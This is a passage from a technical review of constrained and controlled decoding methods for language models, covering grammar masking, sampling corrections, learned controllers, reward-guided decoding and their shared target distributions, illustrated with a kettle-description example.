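where $Z$ is the probability that an unconstrained response is valid. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) formally defines both distributions and treats them as separate targets. The number $Z$ is the same for every text, so conditioning keeps valid texts in their original proportions. The product of the $Z_t$ depends on the path. The more probability the mask removes along the way, the larger the boost a text receives, so masking favours texts that the model was reluctant to finish in the required way.

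For example, suppose the record's guarantee field must say either "two years" or "24 months". Without a mask, the model starts with "two" 90% of the time, but then usually writes "two-year guarantee" and continues with "years" only 10% of the time. It starts with "24" 10% of the time and always continues with "months". The mask allows both openings because each can lead to a valid ending, but it forces "years" after "two". The masked model therefore writes "two years" 90% of the time and "24 months" 10% of the time. The unmasked model writes "two years" with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and "24 months" with probability 0.1 × 1 = 0.10, so conditioning on validity gives about 47% for "two years" and 53% for "24 months".

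The distortion is harmless here because both answers are true, but Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a harmful case in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which the model wrote correctly about 90% of the time. Then they added a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1. Under masking, only 30% of the model's answers were correct. It chose 0 as its first digit about half the time, after which the grammar allowed only 00000.

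### Correcting the distortion by sampling

Rejection sampling lets the model write freely and discards every invalid response, which gives exactly the right distribution. It takes $1/Z$ attempts on average, which is about five for the guarantee field but a thousand if the model obeys the rule once in a thousand tries.

Park and colleagues call the problem of matching the conditional distribution grammar-aligned decoding. The exact next-token rule is

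$$p(x_t\mid x_{<t},\text{valid})\ \propto\ p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;c(x_{\le t}),$$

where $c$ is the probability that the model, writing freely from that point, would produce a valid text. In the guarantee example, $c$ is 0.1 after "two" and 1 after "24". Masking in effect replaces every value of $c$ above zero with 1. The true value is usually impossible to compute, because it is a sum over all possible continuations.

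Their algorithm, ASAp, learns $c$ from repeated sampling. It starts with ordinary masking and records how much probability the mask blocks along each text. If the first sample is "two years", the algorithm records that the mask blocked 90% of the probability after "two" and lowers its estimate of $c$ there from 1 to 0.1. The second sample then follows the 47–53 split. The estimates are never too low, and Park and colleagues prove that they converge to the true values.

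ASAp can converge very slowly on longer texts. In tests with 2,000 samples from Mistral-7B on each of 36 problems, the distribution barely improved on some problems. On one program-writing problem, 1,588 of ASAp's samples were correct, compared with 12 for masking, but on another ASAp got only 69 right and masking got 363. ASAp also doesn't improve the first sample, and its estimates apply to a single prompt, so it suits someone who wants many outputs for one request, such as a varied set of software tests. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) proposes a compromise. When generation hits a forbidden token, masking replaces only that token and ASAp begins a new text. The compromise goes back a random distance, most often to a recent point where the model's prediction was uncertain.

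Sequential Monte Carlo works within a single request by writing several texts in parallel. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, applied it to language models at a cost similar to that of beam search. In the version by Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, each step has three parts:

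1. **Extend.** Add a token to every partial text, using the mask.
2. **Reweight.** Multiply each text's weight by its $Z_t$, which puts back the factor that masking divided out.
3. **Resample.** Draw a new set of partial texts in proportion to the weights, so that promising ones multiply and others disappear.

With ten texts for the guarantee field, about nine will start with "two" and one with "24". At the next step, $Z_t$ is 0.1 for each of the nine and 1 for the other, so the nine have a total weight of 0.9 against 1 for the other, which again gives 47% and 53%. But this only works if at least one text starts with "24", and about a third of the time none of the ten will. Using more texts improves the approximation but takes more computation. Resampling also reduces variety, because after a few steps a handful of texts can carry almost all the weight (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025,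 *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*).

Loula and colleagues tested the method with ten texts. On database queries, accuracy was 55.9% with masking and 59.7% with corrected weights. On a task of stating a robot's goal in a planning language, the correction made no significant difference. The researchers call the gains from the correction modest and suggest that masking may distort code less than ordinary prose.

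Checks too slow to run on every possible token, such as executing half-written code, brought larger gains. Adding a simulation of the plan to the mask raised accuracy on the goal task from 8.6% to 28.9%, and the full method, which also corrects the weights and resamples, reached 41.9%. But the simulation used the correct plan, which a real user might not have. These checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

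### Estimating whether a text can still be finished

Another approach estimates $c$ with a second, simpler model. Ctrl-G, a system described in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024), uses a hidden Markov model. Such a model moves among a fixed number of hidden states, and each state determines the probabilities of the next state and of the token written there. Because these probabilities depend only on the current state, a program can work backwards from the last token and calculate exactly how likely a text is, under this model, to satisfy an automaton from any point.

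Ctrl-G first trains the hidden Markov model on text sampled from the language model. The user then writes the rule as an automaton. At each step, the system multiplies the language model's probability for every token by the simpler model's estimate that the finished text will satisfy the rule:

$$p_{\text{Ctrl-G}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\ \propto\ p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;p_{\text{HMM}}(\text{rule satisfied}\mid x_{\le t}).$$

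The estimate is zero whenever the text can no longer satisfy the rule within the length limit, so the output always follows the rule. Only the relative probabilities of the valid texts are approximate.

This matters most for rules about text that comes later. When a sentence had to end with "in the park", a masking tool wrote an unrelated fragment and added the phrase at the end, while Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park". In the kettle example, a mask that ends the response at the fifty-fifth word may cut off a sentence, whereas Ctrl-G can favour wording that leaves room to mention the guarantee and finish the sentence.

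The hidden Markov model needs training only once per language model and then works for any rule. Generating $n$ tokens takes time proportional to $nmh^2$, where $m$ is the number of arrows in the automaton and $h$ the number of hidden states. Dang and colleagues, who combine this kind of estimate with sequential Monte Carlo, needed about two GPU-hours to sample the training text and up to three more to train the hidden Markov model. Generation was 3 to 10 times slower than without constraints, depending on $h$.

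Complicated rules can also make the automaton too large. Ctrl-G needs a deterministic automaton, which is in exactly one state at a time. For an SQL grammar, Dang and colleagues had a nondeterministic automaton, which can be in several states at once, with about 32,000 token-level states. They ran out of memory when they tried to build the deterministic equivalent.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, use a much smaller predictor. It estimates $c$ from the candidate token and the parser's current state, which the masking software already tracks. They trained it on 1,000 unconstrained samples per grammar, each labelled valid or invalid, so the method requires a model that sometimes produces valid text without constraints. A simple logistic regression came closer to the conditional distribution than masking did on 12 of 14 small grammars. It took 2.5 seconds per text,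 compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp, which the researchers had to stop at 100 samples. They tried only four database queries, and the regression beat masking on three. Each new grammar also needs its own training samples.

*GrammarRL* (2026) instead leaves the mask as it is and changes the language model, using reinforcement learning on complete masked outputs.

### What a mask can't do

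Masking ensures that an answer has the right form, but not that it is true. `{"watts": 1800}` is a valid record for the kettle, but it is false. When Reddy and colleagues asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81, the masked output was a valid record with the answer 27 instead of 14. Even if the shop allowed only numbers from the fact sheet, the model could still put the 2 from the guarantee in the watts field. Requiring a format can also make answers less accurate, though Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, attribute most of that loss to the prompt rather than the mask.

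Masking also requires access to the next-token distribution. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that the method couldn't be used with OpenAI's models, because the company's interface didn't provide that distribution. OpenAI and other providers now run the mask themselves, but customers can use only the formats the provider supports. When Lee and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, constrained decoding was available only for JSON. Using sequential Monte Carlo or Ctrl-G generally requires running an open model.

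The rule must also have a formal definition. Word limits and banned phrases are easy to turn into automata, but tone is not. Ahmed and colleagues give the example "he's got some attitude!", which sounds snarky although no single word makes it so. A classifier can score the finished sentence, but nobody knows an efficient way to turn a neural network's scores into a list of allowed tokens. An exact method would have to generate every possible continuation and run the classifier on each one.

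## How can a learned score steer text while it is being generated?

A soft constraint does not specify a list of forbidden tokens. In the kettle description, "cool" is harmless in "a cool, modern look" but not in "a cool-touch handle", and the decoder has to set the word's probability before the next word is generated. It must therefore predict whether the finished text will comply. Researchers usually train a second model, the controller, to predict this from the unfinished text, or prefix, using mostly labelled texts or preference pairs.

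### Weighing each token by its chance of success

Let $a$ stand for "the finished text complies". Bayes' theorem gives the next-token distribution for compliant texts:

$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t},a)=\frac{P(a\mid x_{\le t})\,P(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{P(a\mid x_{<t})}\ \propto\ P(a\mid x_{\le t})\,P(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so it only rescales the result. The decoder multiplies each token's ordinary probability by the predicted chance of compliance after that token. This is the same rule as in grammar-aligned decoding, with a learned estimate in place of $c$.

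Suppose the text so far is "This stainless steel kettle has a", the constraint is to add no facts, and only three tokens can follow. The numbers are invented:

| Next token | Model's probability | Predicted chance of compliance | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `two` | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.240 | 0.66 |
| `sleek` | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.27 |
| `cool` | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.07 |

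The probability of "cool", originally the most likely word, drops from 50% to 7%, so it can still be chosen. Every output would comply if the predictions were exact, but some violations get through with a trained predictor.

Many systems strengthen the control by raising the predicted chance to a power. With a power of 3, "two" gets 86%, "sleek" 14% and "cool" less than 0.1%. The resulting distribution no longer follows from Bayes' theorem, and stronger control usually makes the text less fluent.

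### The early controllers

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, which changes the model's hidden states, the numbers it has computed from the text so far. Before each token, PPLM uses the gradient of a score for the desired topic or sentiment to find the small change to those numbers that would most increase the score. It takes 3 to 10 steps in that direction and then computes a new next-token distribution. The score can come from a list of topic words, which needs no training, or from a one-layer classifier, which the researchers trained on film reviews labelled by sentiment.

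To keep the text realistic, PPLM adds the usual KL penalty and also mixes the new distribution with the old one.

With word lists, human annotators judged 47% of GPT-2's texts to be on topic, up from 11%. With the sentiment classifier, accuracy rose from 19% to 40%, but average fluency fell from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5. Sampling several ordinary texts and keeping the one the classifier scored highest worked about as well for sentiment (42%), with no loss of fluency. This kind of selection reached only 16% for topics, presumably because GPT-2 often writes a negative sentence by chance but seldom happens to write about a requested topic. Combining steering with selection raised sentiment accuracy to 74%.

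PPLM was also slow. GPT-2 XL took 0.06 seconds per token on its own and 3.1 seconds with PPLM. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) cut this to 0.095 seconds. An ordinary classifier would have to run once for every token in the vocabulary. GeDi uses a small language model trained on texts that each begin with a label, so it can predict the next token under either label. It then applies Bayes' theorem to the two sets of predictions to calculate, for every candidate token at once, the probability that the text fits the desired label.

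Comparing two labels also cancels much of the influence of features that the training texts share. A model trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability under both "positive" and "negative", so the comparison barely raises the word's score. When Krause and colleagues generated text from the same model alone, it tended to turn every prompt into a film review.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, use the contrast more directly. They fine-tune one small model, the expert, on text with the desired attribute and another, the anti-expert, on text without it:

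$$\tilde P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\ \propto\ P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P^+(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{P^-(x_t\mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Here $P^+$ is the expert, $P^-$ the anti-expert and $\alpha$ the strength of control. To reduce toxicity, the researchers trained on about 1.4 million harmless comments and 160,000 toxic ones, all labelled by people. Three minutes of training on about 650 comments still reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level.

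The next table shows the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, according to an automatic detector. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, and lower perplexity usually means more fluent writing.

| System | Chance of a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52% | 25 |
| PPLM | 52% | 33 |
| GeDi | 22% | 60 |
| DExperts | 13% | 32 |

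These are the DExperts team's own tests, so the independent re-evaluations discussed later carry more weight. Sentiment was harder to control when the prompt favored the opposite sentiment. On prompts that GPT-2 had continued negatively 25 times out of 25, DExperts produced a positive continuation only 36% of the time. Raising $\alpha$ strengthened the sentiment but reduced fluency, and the team stopped when further gains in control began to reduce fluency more.

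FUDGE, by Yang and Klein (2021), trains a classifier directly on prefixes. It cuts each labelled text after every token and gives each prefix the label of the full text. If a kettle description ends with an invented handle, even its harmless opening "This kettle" is labelled a violation. The same opening is labelled compliant when it comes from a compliant description, so the classifier learns how often texts that start this way end up complying.

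Yang and Klein tested FUDGE by having GPT-2 complete rhyming couplets. The second line had to follow the metre, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. They trained a small predictor for each requirement on 10 million texts sampled from GPT-2. A program could check all three requirements, so the data needed no human labels.

FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and 0% for PPLM. The checker passed only 45% of Shakespeare's own lines. In one couplet, FUDGE wrote "That's pretty clear", where "pretty" filled the syllables needed to put the rhyme in the right place. But perplexity rose from 44 to 71. Yang and Klein also warn that FUDGE can't guarantee compliance, because its predictions are approximate and it considers only the 200 most probable tokens at each step.

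### Steering by expected reward

Reward models score responses on a scale, and developers often already have one. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses such a model to steer generation without further training. At each step, the reward model scores the text so far with each of the most probable next tokens added. ARGS multiplies each score by a weight, adds it to the language model's score for that token, and picks the token with the highest total. In the researchers' tests, this raised the average reward by about 20% over greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

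Scoring this often takes a lot of compute. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) tests ARGS with 25 candidates per step, which would mean about 1,750 evaluations for a 70-token kettle description. The more basic problem is that reward models learn from finished responses, so a low score for an unfinished sentence such as "This stainless steel kettle has a" is a poor guide to how it will end.

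Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, blame this mismatch for ARGS's poor results in their experiments. In all 12 combinations of dataset, language model and reward model, ARGS received lower rewards than picking the best of 1,024 finished responses to each prompt. The gap also reflects the much larger amount of computing needed to generate that many responses.

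Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a prefix scorer instead. It estimates the value $V$ of a prefix, which is the average reward of the finished responses the original model would write from there. The next-token rule is

$$\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;e^{\lambda V(x,y_{\le t})}.$$

It resembles the solution $\pi^*$ from preference training, applied one token at a time. With $\lambda=1$, if one token raises the expected reward by 1 more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by about 2.7.

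Mudgal and colleagues train the scorer in two ways. In the first, which follows FUDGE, the original model writes complete responses, the reward model scores them, and each response's score becomes the target for all its prefixes. The second, CD-Q, can use responses from any source. The target for an unfinished prefix is the average of the scorer's own values across possible next tokens, weighted by the original model's probabilities. Only finished responses use the actual reward as their target. When the reward represents human preferences, as in their tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, the reward model is trained on preference pairs.

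The scorer can act on every token or on blocks of tokens. With blocks, the model writes, say, four continuations of 16 tokens, the scorer picks one, and the process repeats. On helpfulness and harmlessness, token-wise control brought little improvement over other methods, while block-wise control helped substantially. Larger blocks, up to the 32 tokens tested, generally gave better results for the same KL divergence from the original model.

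Even on finished responses, the prefix scorers agreed with human preferences on only 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model and 50% for guessing. Mudgal and colleagues attribute the low agreement to noisy training data. Still, a scorer trained for one model also worked with larger models without retraining, so a developer may not need a new one after every model update.

*GenARM* (2024) builds the reward out of scores for single tokens. As *PARM* (2025) explains, its autoregressive reward model is itself a language model, $\pi_\theta$, and the reward for a response is the sum of that model's log-probabilities:

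$$r(x,y)=\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Putting this reward into the formula for $\pi^*$ turns $e^{r/\beta}$ into a product with one factor per token. At each step, the decoder can multiply each token's original probability by $\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$ and rescale. A single pass through the reward model scores every possible next token.

The training data consists of preference pairs, and the original model writes both responses in each pair. Each label covers a whole response, so the reward model must learn from many pairs which tokens made the difference. A developer can also train several of these reward models and combine them. According to *UniARM* (2026), GenARM adds them with weights that reflect the user's priorities, so a shop could give more weight to brevity for one customer and to politeness for another without retraining.

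### Waiting for the finished text

Best-of-$N$ sampling scores only complete responses. The language model writes $N$ of them, a reward model scores each one, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The method needs no training data beyond the data used to train the reward model, and a verifier can do the scoring instead.

With a perfect scorer, the method fails only when all $N$ responses fail. If 30% of the model's kettle descriptions comply, the chance that at least one complies is 76% with four responses and 97% with ten. If only 1% comply, the chance is 39% even with 50 responses. The user also has to wait until every response is complete, whereas block-wise control can release text after each block.

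Block-wise control can also need far fewer samples than best-of-$N$. When Mudgal and colleagues rewarded longer responses, six candidates per block did about as well as 50 full responses, at a similar KL divergence. But length is an easy reward to predict, and block-wise control fell short of best-of-$N$ on helpfulness and harmlessness and on summary quality.

A larger $N$ can make the result worse when the scorer is imperfect. Suppose one description in 100 contains an invented detail that earns it the highest possible score. A batch of four has a 4% chance of including such a description, and a batch of 100 has a 63% chance. The search finds responses that the scorer overrates as well as good ones, a problem researchers call over-optimisation. Token-wise and block-wise control carry the same risk because each step favours whatever the scorer overrates.

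Mudgal and colleagues limited their comparisons to KL divergences below 10, because models show clear signs of overfitting to the reward above that. A milder case appeared when they controlled for helpfulness and harmlessness, which made responses longer. The win rate dropped when they added a penalty to keep the length unchanged, so some of the original gain may have come from length.

### Searching more efficiently

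Best-of-$N$ draws each response independently, whereas Kanai and colleagues' method, AISP, uses the rewards from one round of responses to guide the next. It adds random noise to the pre-logits, the numbers that the model's last layer turns into token scores. After generating 32 responses this way, it averages their noise, giving more weight to responses with higher rewards, and centres the next round's noise on that average. After 32 rounds, it returns the best of all 1,024 responses. The reward model scores only finished text, and AISP needs no further training data. RE-Control, an earlier method that also adjusts the pre-logits, needed a value function trained on data from 349,000 prompts and earned lower rewards.

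AISP earned a higher average reward than ordinary best-of-1,024 in all 12 settings. With Llama-3-8B and the UltraRM reward model on one dataset, the reward rose from −2.38 to −1.39. GPT-4's comparisons favored AISP less clearly, with its responses winning 51% of the time in that setting and best-of-$N$'s winning 42%. Across the 12 settings, AISP was ahead in nine, level in two and slightly behind in one. Part of the gain in reward therefore seems to come from fitting the reward model's scoring rather than from better answers. AISP's rounds also have to run one after another, although processing several prompts together kept the extra time to 8% in one test.

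*Test-Time Adaptive Decoding Policy via Learning for Self-Improving Generation* (Bhardwaj, Ong and colleagues, 2026) controls the sampling settings instead of scoring tokens. At each step, a small network sets the temperature, which makes the distribution sharper or flatter, and top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens. The researchers trained this network with PPO on 100 prompts per dataset. The reward favored summaries that overlapped with a reference summary, had a suitable length and covered the source, and it penalized repetition and unfinished endings.

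On book chapters, the 2-billion-parameter Granite model scored 0.277 with the learned settings, 0.212 with a fixed temperature of 0.3 and 0.147 with greedy decoding. These scores come from the same reward the network was trained to maximise. In a test on scientific articles where the reward measured only overlap with the reference, the learned settings scored 0.169 and the fixed temperature 0.170. The improvement therefore depended on the extra terms in the reward, and the results don't show that people would prefer the summaries.

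### Guidance in diffusion language models

A language model can also act as its own controller. Classifier-free guidance runs the model twice, once with an instruction and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde P(x_t)\ \propto\ P(x_t\mid\text{instruction})\left(\frac{P(x_t\mid\text{instruction})}{P(x_t\mid\text{no instruction})}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

Suppose the instruction "add no facts" raises the probability of "two" from 20% to 30%, leaves "sleek" at 20% and lowers "cool" from 60% to 50%. With $\gamma=1$, guidance raises "two" further to 42% and lowers "cool" to 39%. Chang, Cohen and Sung (2023), in *Characterizing Tradeoffs in Language Model Decoding with Informational Interpretations*, show that guidance with a classifier and guidance without one both balance a gain in compliance against KL divergence from the original model. The first measures the gain with a classifier.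 The second measures it by how much the instruction changes the model's own probabilities, so it needs no labelled data.

The technique comes from image generation, and researchers also use it in diffusion language models, which start with a response of all blanks and fill it in over many steps, in no fixed order. Developers usually keep the guidance strength $\gamma$ constant across these steps. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (Zhou and Van de Cruys, 2026) instead uses PPO to learn when guidance should be strong and when it should be weak in LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model. The training required 3,000 prompts per task and an automatic score for the results.

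They gave the reward only at the end, because half-blank text says little about the final response, which is the problem of unfinished text in another form. From the sampled runs they then derived one fixed schedule for each task. The first task in the table was to shorten a sentence to between 40% and 80% of its length, and the second was to make a negative sentence positive:

| Guidance | Length limit met | Perplexity | Sentiment changed | Perplexity |
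|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant strength | 76.0% | 302 | 32.8% | 137 |
| Rising along a cosine curve | 87.2% | 379 | 38.2% | 326 |
| Learned schedule | 92.8% | 206 | 40.2% | 110 |

Increasing guidance strength over time improved control but made the text less fluent. The learned schedules improved both control and fluency. Guidance for length peaked in the early to middle steps, when the sentence was taking shape, while guidance for sentiment started strong and then declined. Some of the loss of fluency under strong control may therefore come from applying it at the wrong time. The model still failed to change the sentiment in about 60% of cases, and Zhou and Van de Cruys acknowledge that diffusion models remain less fluent than ordinary language models.

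### A perfect score and a useless text

Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, studied text generation guided only by a classifier's score. In their models, a short code of numbers controls the writing, and small classifiers predict attributes such as sentiment and tense from the code. To request a combination of attributes, a user can search for a code that the classifiers label with that combination, a method the paper calls classifier inversion.

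The generated text matched the requested attributes only about as often as guessing would, even though the search found codes that the classifiers scored highly, as intended, and the measurements taken during training looked healthy. On restaurant reviews with four requested attributes, average accuracy was between 41% and 47% for four language models, and guessing would give about 42.5%. A judge model rated none of 20 samples as a fluent review. Many were repetitive loops or text unrelated to restaurants.

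This happened because the search left the region of codes the writing model had learned to use. On a standard measure of distance from the training codes, the inverted codes scored 3.3 to 3.7, compared with about 1 for the code of a real review. Adding a penalty for leaving that region raised accuracy to 57% with GPT-2 and 53% with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and made the text far more fluent. PPLM's KL penalty plays a similar role, and Bing and Shao argue that such penalties had hidden how badly the classifier score works alone.

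A simpler method worked better than the search. The researchers trained a small network, in less than a minute, to predict the average code of training reviews with the requested labels. Its average accuracy on a combination of attributes missing from the training data was 55% to 76%, depending on the language model. The failed codes had scored well on the measure that the search was maximising, so the researchers could see the difference only because they graded the finished reviews with separate classifiers.

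## Are the three families aiming at the same output distribution?

Preference training approximates $\pi^*$, the distribution obtained by multiplying the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling them. Controlled decoding applies a very similar formula one token at a time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain the overlap by treating the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence. On this view, $\pi^*$ is the posterior, meaning the prior updated on the evidence. Training adjusts the model's weights to approximate the posterior, while decoding methods sample from it without changing the weights.

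For a constraint that a response either meets or fails, a simpler target is the reference model conditioned on compliance, which is also the target in grammar-aligned decoding. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that, of all distributions that never break the constraint, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) prove in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that if the reward is 1 for compliance and 0 otherwise, $\pi^*$ approaches this distribution as $\beta$ falls to zero.

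Under ideal conditions, each family reaches one of these two targets. A developer can sample responses from the reference model, discard the violations and fine-tune on the rest. With unlimited samples and a flexible enough model, the SFT loss is lowest at the conditioned distribution. Preference optimisation with exact rewards fits $\pi^*$. Rejection sampling draws from the conditioned distribution directly. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) makes it faster without changing the output distribution. It records each forbidden continuation it meets and subtracts that continuation's probability from later draws.

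### A worked example

Suppose the reference model can write only three descriptions of the kettle. The first mentions a cool-touch handle, which breaks the rule against adding facts. The other two are faithful, but one opens with the capacity and the other with the guarantee.

| Description | Reference model | $\pi^*$ with $\beta=0.5$ | Best-of-4 | Conditioned on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
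| Invented handle | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Faithful, capacity first | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Faithful, guarantee first | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| **Compliance rate** | **0.40** | **0.83** | **0.87** | **1** |

For $\pi^*$, the reward multiplies the probability of each faithful description by $e^{1/0.5}$, or about 7.4. The three numbers become 0.60, 2.22 and 0.74, and dividing them by their sum gives the $\pi^*$ column in the table. Best-of-4 fails only if all four samples mention the handle, which happens with probability $0.6^4$, or 0.13. Otherwise it picks at random among the faithful samples.

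The capacity-first description stays three times as likely as the guarantee-first one in every column, because both receive the same reward. The methods differ only in how much they lower the violation's probability. Best-of-4 here is exactly $\pi^*$ with $\beta$ at about 0.43. With graded rewards the match is only approximate, but *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, in a simplified setting, that best-of-$N$ and $\pi^*$ become close for long responses and large $N$.

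A model that always wrote the capacity-first description would also comply every time. But its KL divergence from the reference model would be 1.20, compared with 0.92 for the conditioned distribution, and the shop would get the same text for every kettle.

Some decoding methods have a slightly different target even with a perfect scorer. Masking can change the 3-to-1 ratio, as the guarantee field showed. Mudgal and colleagues note that their objective applies to single tokens and the usual one to whole responses. If half the continuations after some token comply and $\beta=0.5$, the exact rule for $\pi^*$ averages the factors for failing and complying continuations, 1 and 7.4, and multiplies the token's probability by 4.2. Mudgal and colleagues' rule averages the rewards first and multiplies by $e^{0.5/0.5}$, or 2.7, so it raises the probability of promising but uncertain openings less.

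### Two directions of KL divergence

When a model can't match its target exactly, the distribution it learns depends on how training measures the mismatch. SFT minimises the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target}\,\|\,\text{model})$, which averages over responses from the target. KL-penalised reward training minimises the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{target})$, which averages over the model's own responses.

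Suppose the target is $\pi^*$ with $\beta=0.25$, which gives the three descriptions 0.03, 0.73 and 0.24, and that a very limited model can manage only one of two distributions:

| Option | Handle | Capacity first | Guarantee first | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.59 | **0.25** |
| Broad | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.20 | **0.19** | 0.36 |

Forward KL favours the broad option because the narrow one almost never produces a description that the target produces a quarter of the time. Reverse KL favours the narrow option because the broad one mentions the handle far too often. Models trained by imitation therefore tend to keep variety but produce some violations, while models trained on reward tend to comply more but lose variety.

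Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, describes PPO as also minimising the forward divergence. But the usual objective, as derived earlier, minimises the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Fan also shows how to fit $\pi^*$ by imitation, sampling responses from the reference model and weighting each one's SFT loss by $e^{r/\beta}$. In the example, each faithful description would count 7.4 times as much as one with the handle.

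Kruszewski and colleagues tested the effect of the divergence's direction on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs for Lean, a program that checks them automatically. The model trained with GRPO did much better than the starting model on a single attempt, but the starting model did better when each had 16 attempts per problem. Their own training method has a setting that moves gradually between the forward and reverse divergences. The model solved more problems within 256 attempts than any other they tested when the setting was near the forward end, and it matched reinforcement learning on single attempts when the setting was near the reverse end.

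Direction is probably only part of the explanation. The main GRPO run had no KL penalty, so its objective didn't reward variety. A version with a strong KL penalty improved on single attempts and still solved most of the problems that the starting model could solve given many attempts.

### Other reasons why real systems diverge

SFT data usually come from another model. If a teacher opens with the guarantee eight times out of nine, its filtered descriptions will all comply, but the student will learn a 1 to 8 ratio of other openings to this one, instead of 3 to 1. The SFT target doesn't depend on the student's earlier output distribution.

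Data are also finite. If the developer samples only ten descriptions, there is a 35% chance that none is the guarantee-first version, and SFT on the descriptions that are kept will then push its probability down. Under the Bradley–Terry model, any finite reward gap implies that the worse response sometimes wins. If a script labels the preference pairs and always chooses the faithful description, only an infinite gap fits the labels, so DPO keeps widening the margin and $\beta$ no longer determines where it should stop. Reward models improve slowly with more data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the best true reward that best-of-$N$ could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

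Because the methods share a target, a scorer's mistakes affect all of them. If the judge fails to detect the handle, all three descriptions get the same reward, and every method in the first table returns the original model. If the judge gives the extra detail a reward of 2, compliance falls from 40% to 8% under $\pi^*$ with $\beta=0.5$ and to 3% with best-of-4. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a badly chosen target, as in these cases, from a poor approximation of the target. Better training or more sampling helps only with poor approximation.

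Even with perfect data, fine-tuning alone can't rule out violations. Kim and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, some checkable constraints have a conditioned distribution that no efficient token-by-token model matches.

Their solution, GUARD, trains a model to approximate the conditioned distribution and then applies rejection sampling to its output. Suppose training brings the three probabilities to 0.10, 0.72 and 0.18. Rejection sampling now needs 1.1 attempts on average instead of 2.5, and every output complies. In exchange for this speed, the ratio between the faithful descriptions rises from 3 to 4. Kim and colleagues prove that the forward KL divergence of the trained model from the target is the sum of one term for the remaining distortion and one for the rejected attempts. In this example, the divergence is 0.113, of which the distortion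 accounts for only 0.007.

### Training a model on its own best outputs

GUARD filters outputs as its last step, but a developer can also use the filter only to make training data. Out of 1,000 descriptions from the reference model, about 400 will pass: 300 that open with the capacity and 100 with the guarantee. SFT on those 400 moves the effect of rejection sampling into the weights. SFT on best-of-$N$ winners does the same for best-of-$N$, and afterwards the model needs only one attempt per request.

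*Preference-Guided Reflective Sampling for Aligning Language Models* (Ye and Ng, 2024) tries to find better winning responses. Ye and Ng add a plain-language preference to the prompt, such as a wish for concise answers. The language model writes eight responses, and a reward model picks the best. The language model then comments on how to improve that response and writes eight revisions. The best of all 16 becomes an SFT example. They trained Llama-2-13B this way for three rounds, with 10,000 new prompts in each.

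GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers to 200 prompts with its own, given a preference for detailed, in-depth responses. The trained model won 43.2% of the time. Without the revision step it won 39.2%, and when the preference also appeared only in the test prompts, it won 30.8%. Including the preference in the training prompts therefore raised the win rate about twice as much as the revision step, which added four percentage points, or eight prompts. When asked for concise answers, the fully trained model averaged 199 tokens, while the one that saw preferences only at test time averaged 176.

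### Making preference pairs by steering

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ICON²*, use steering to make both halves of a preference pair:

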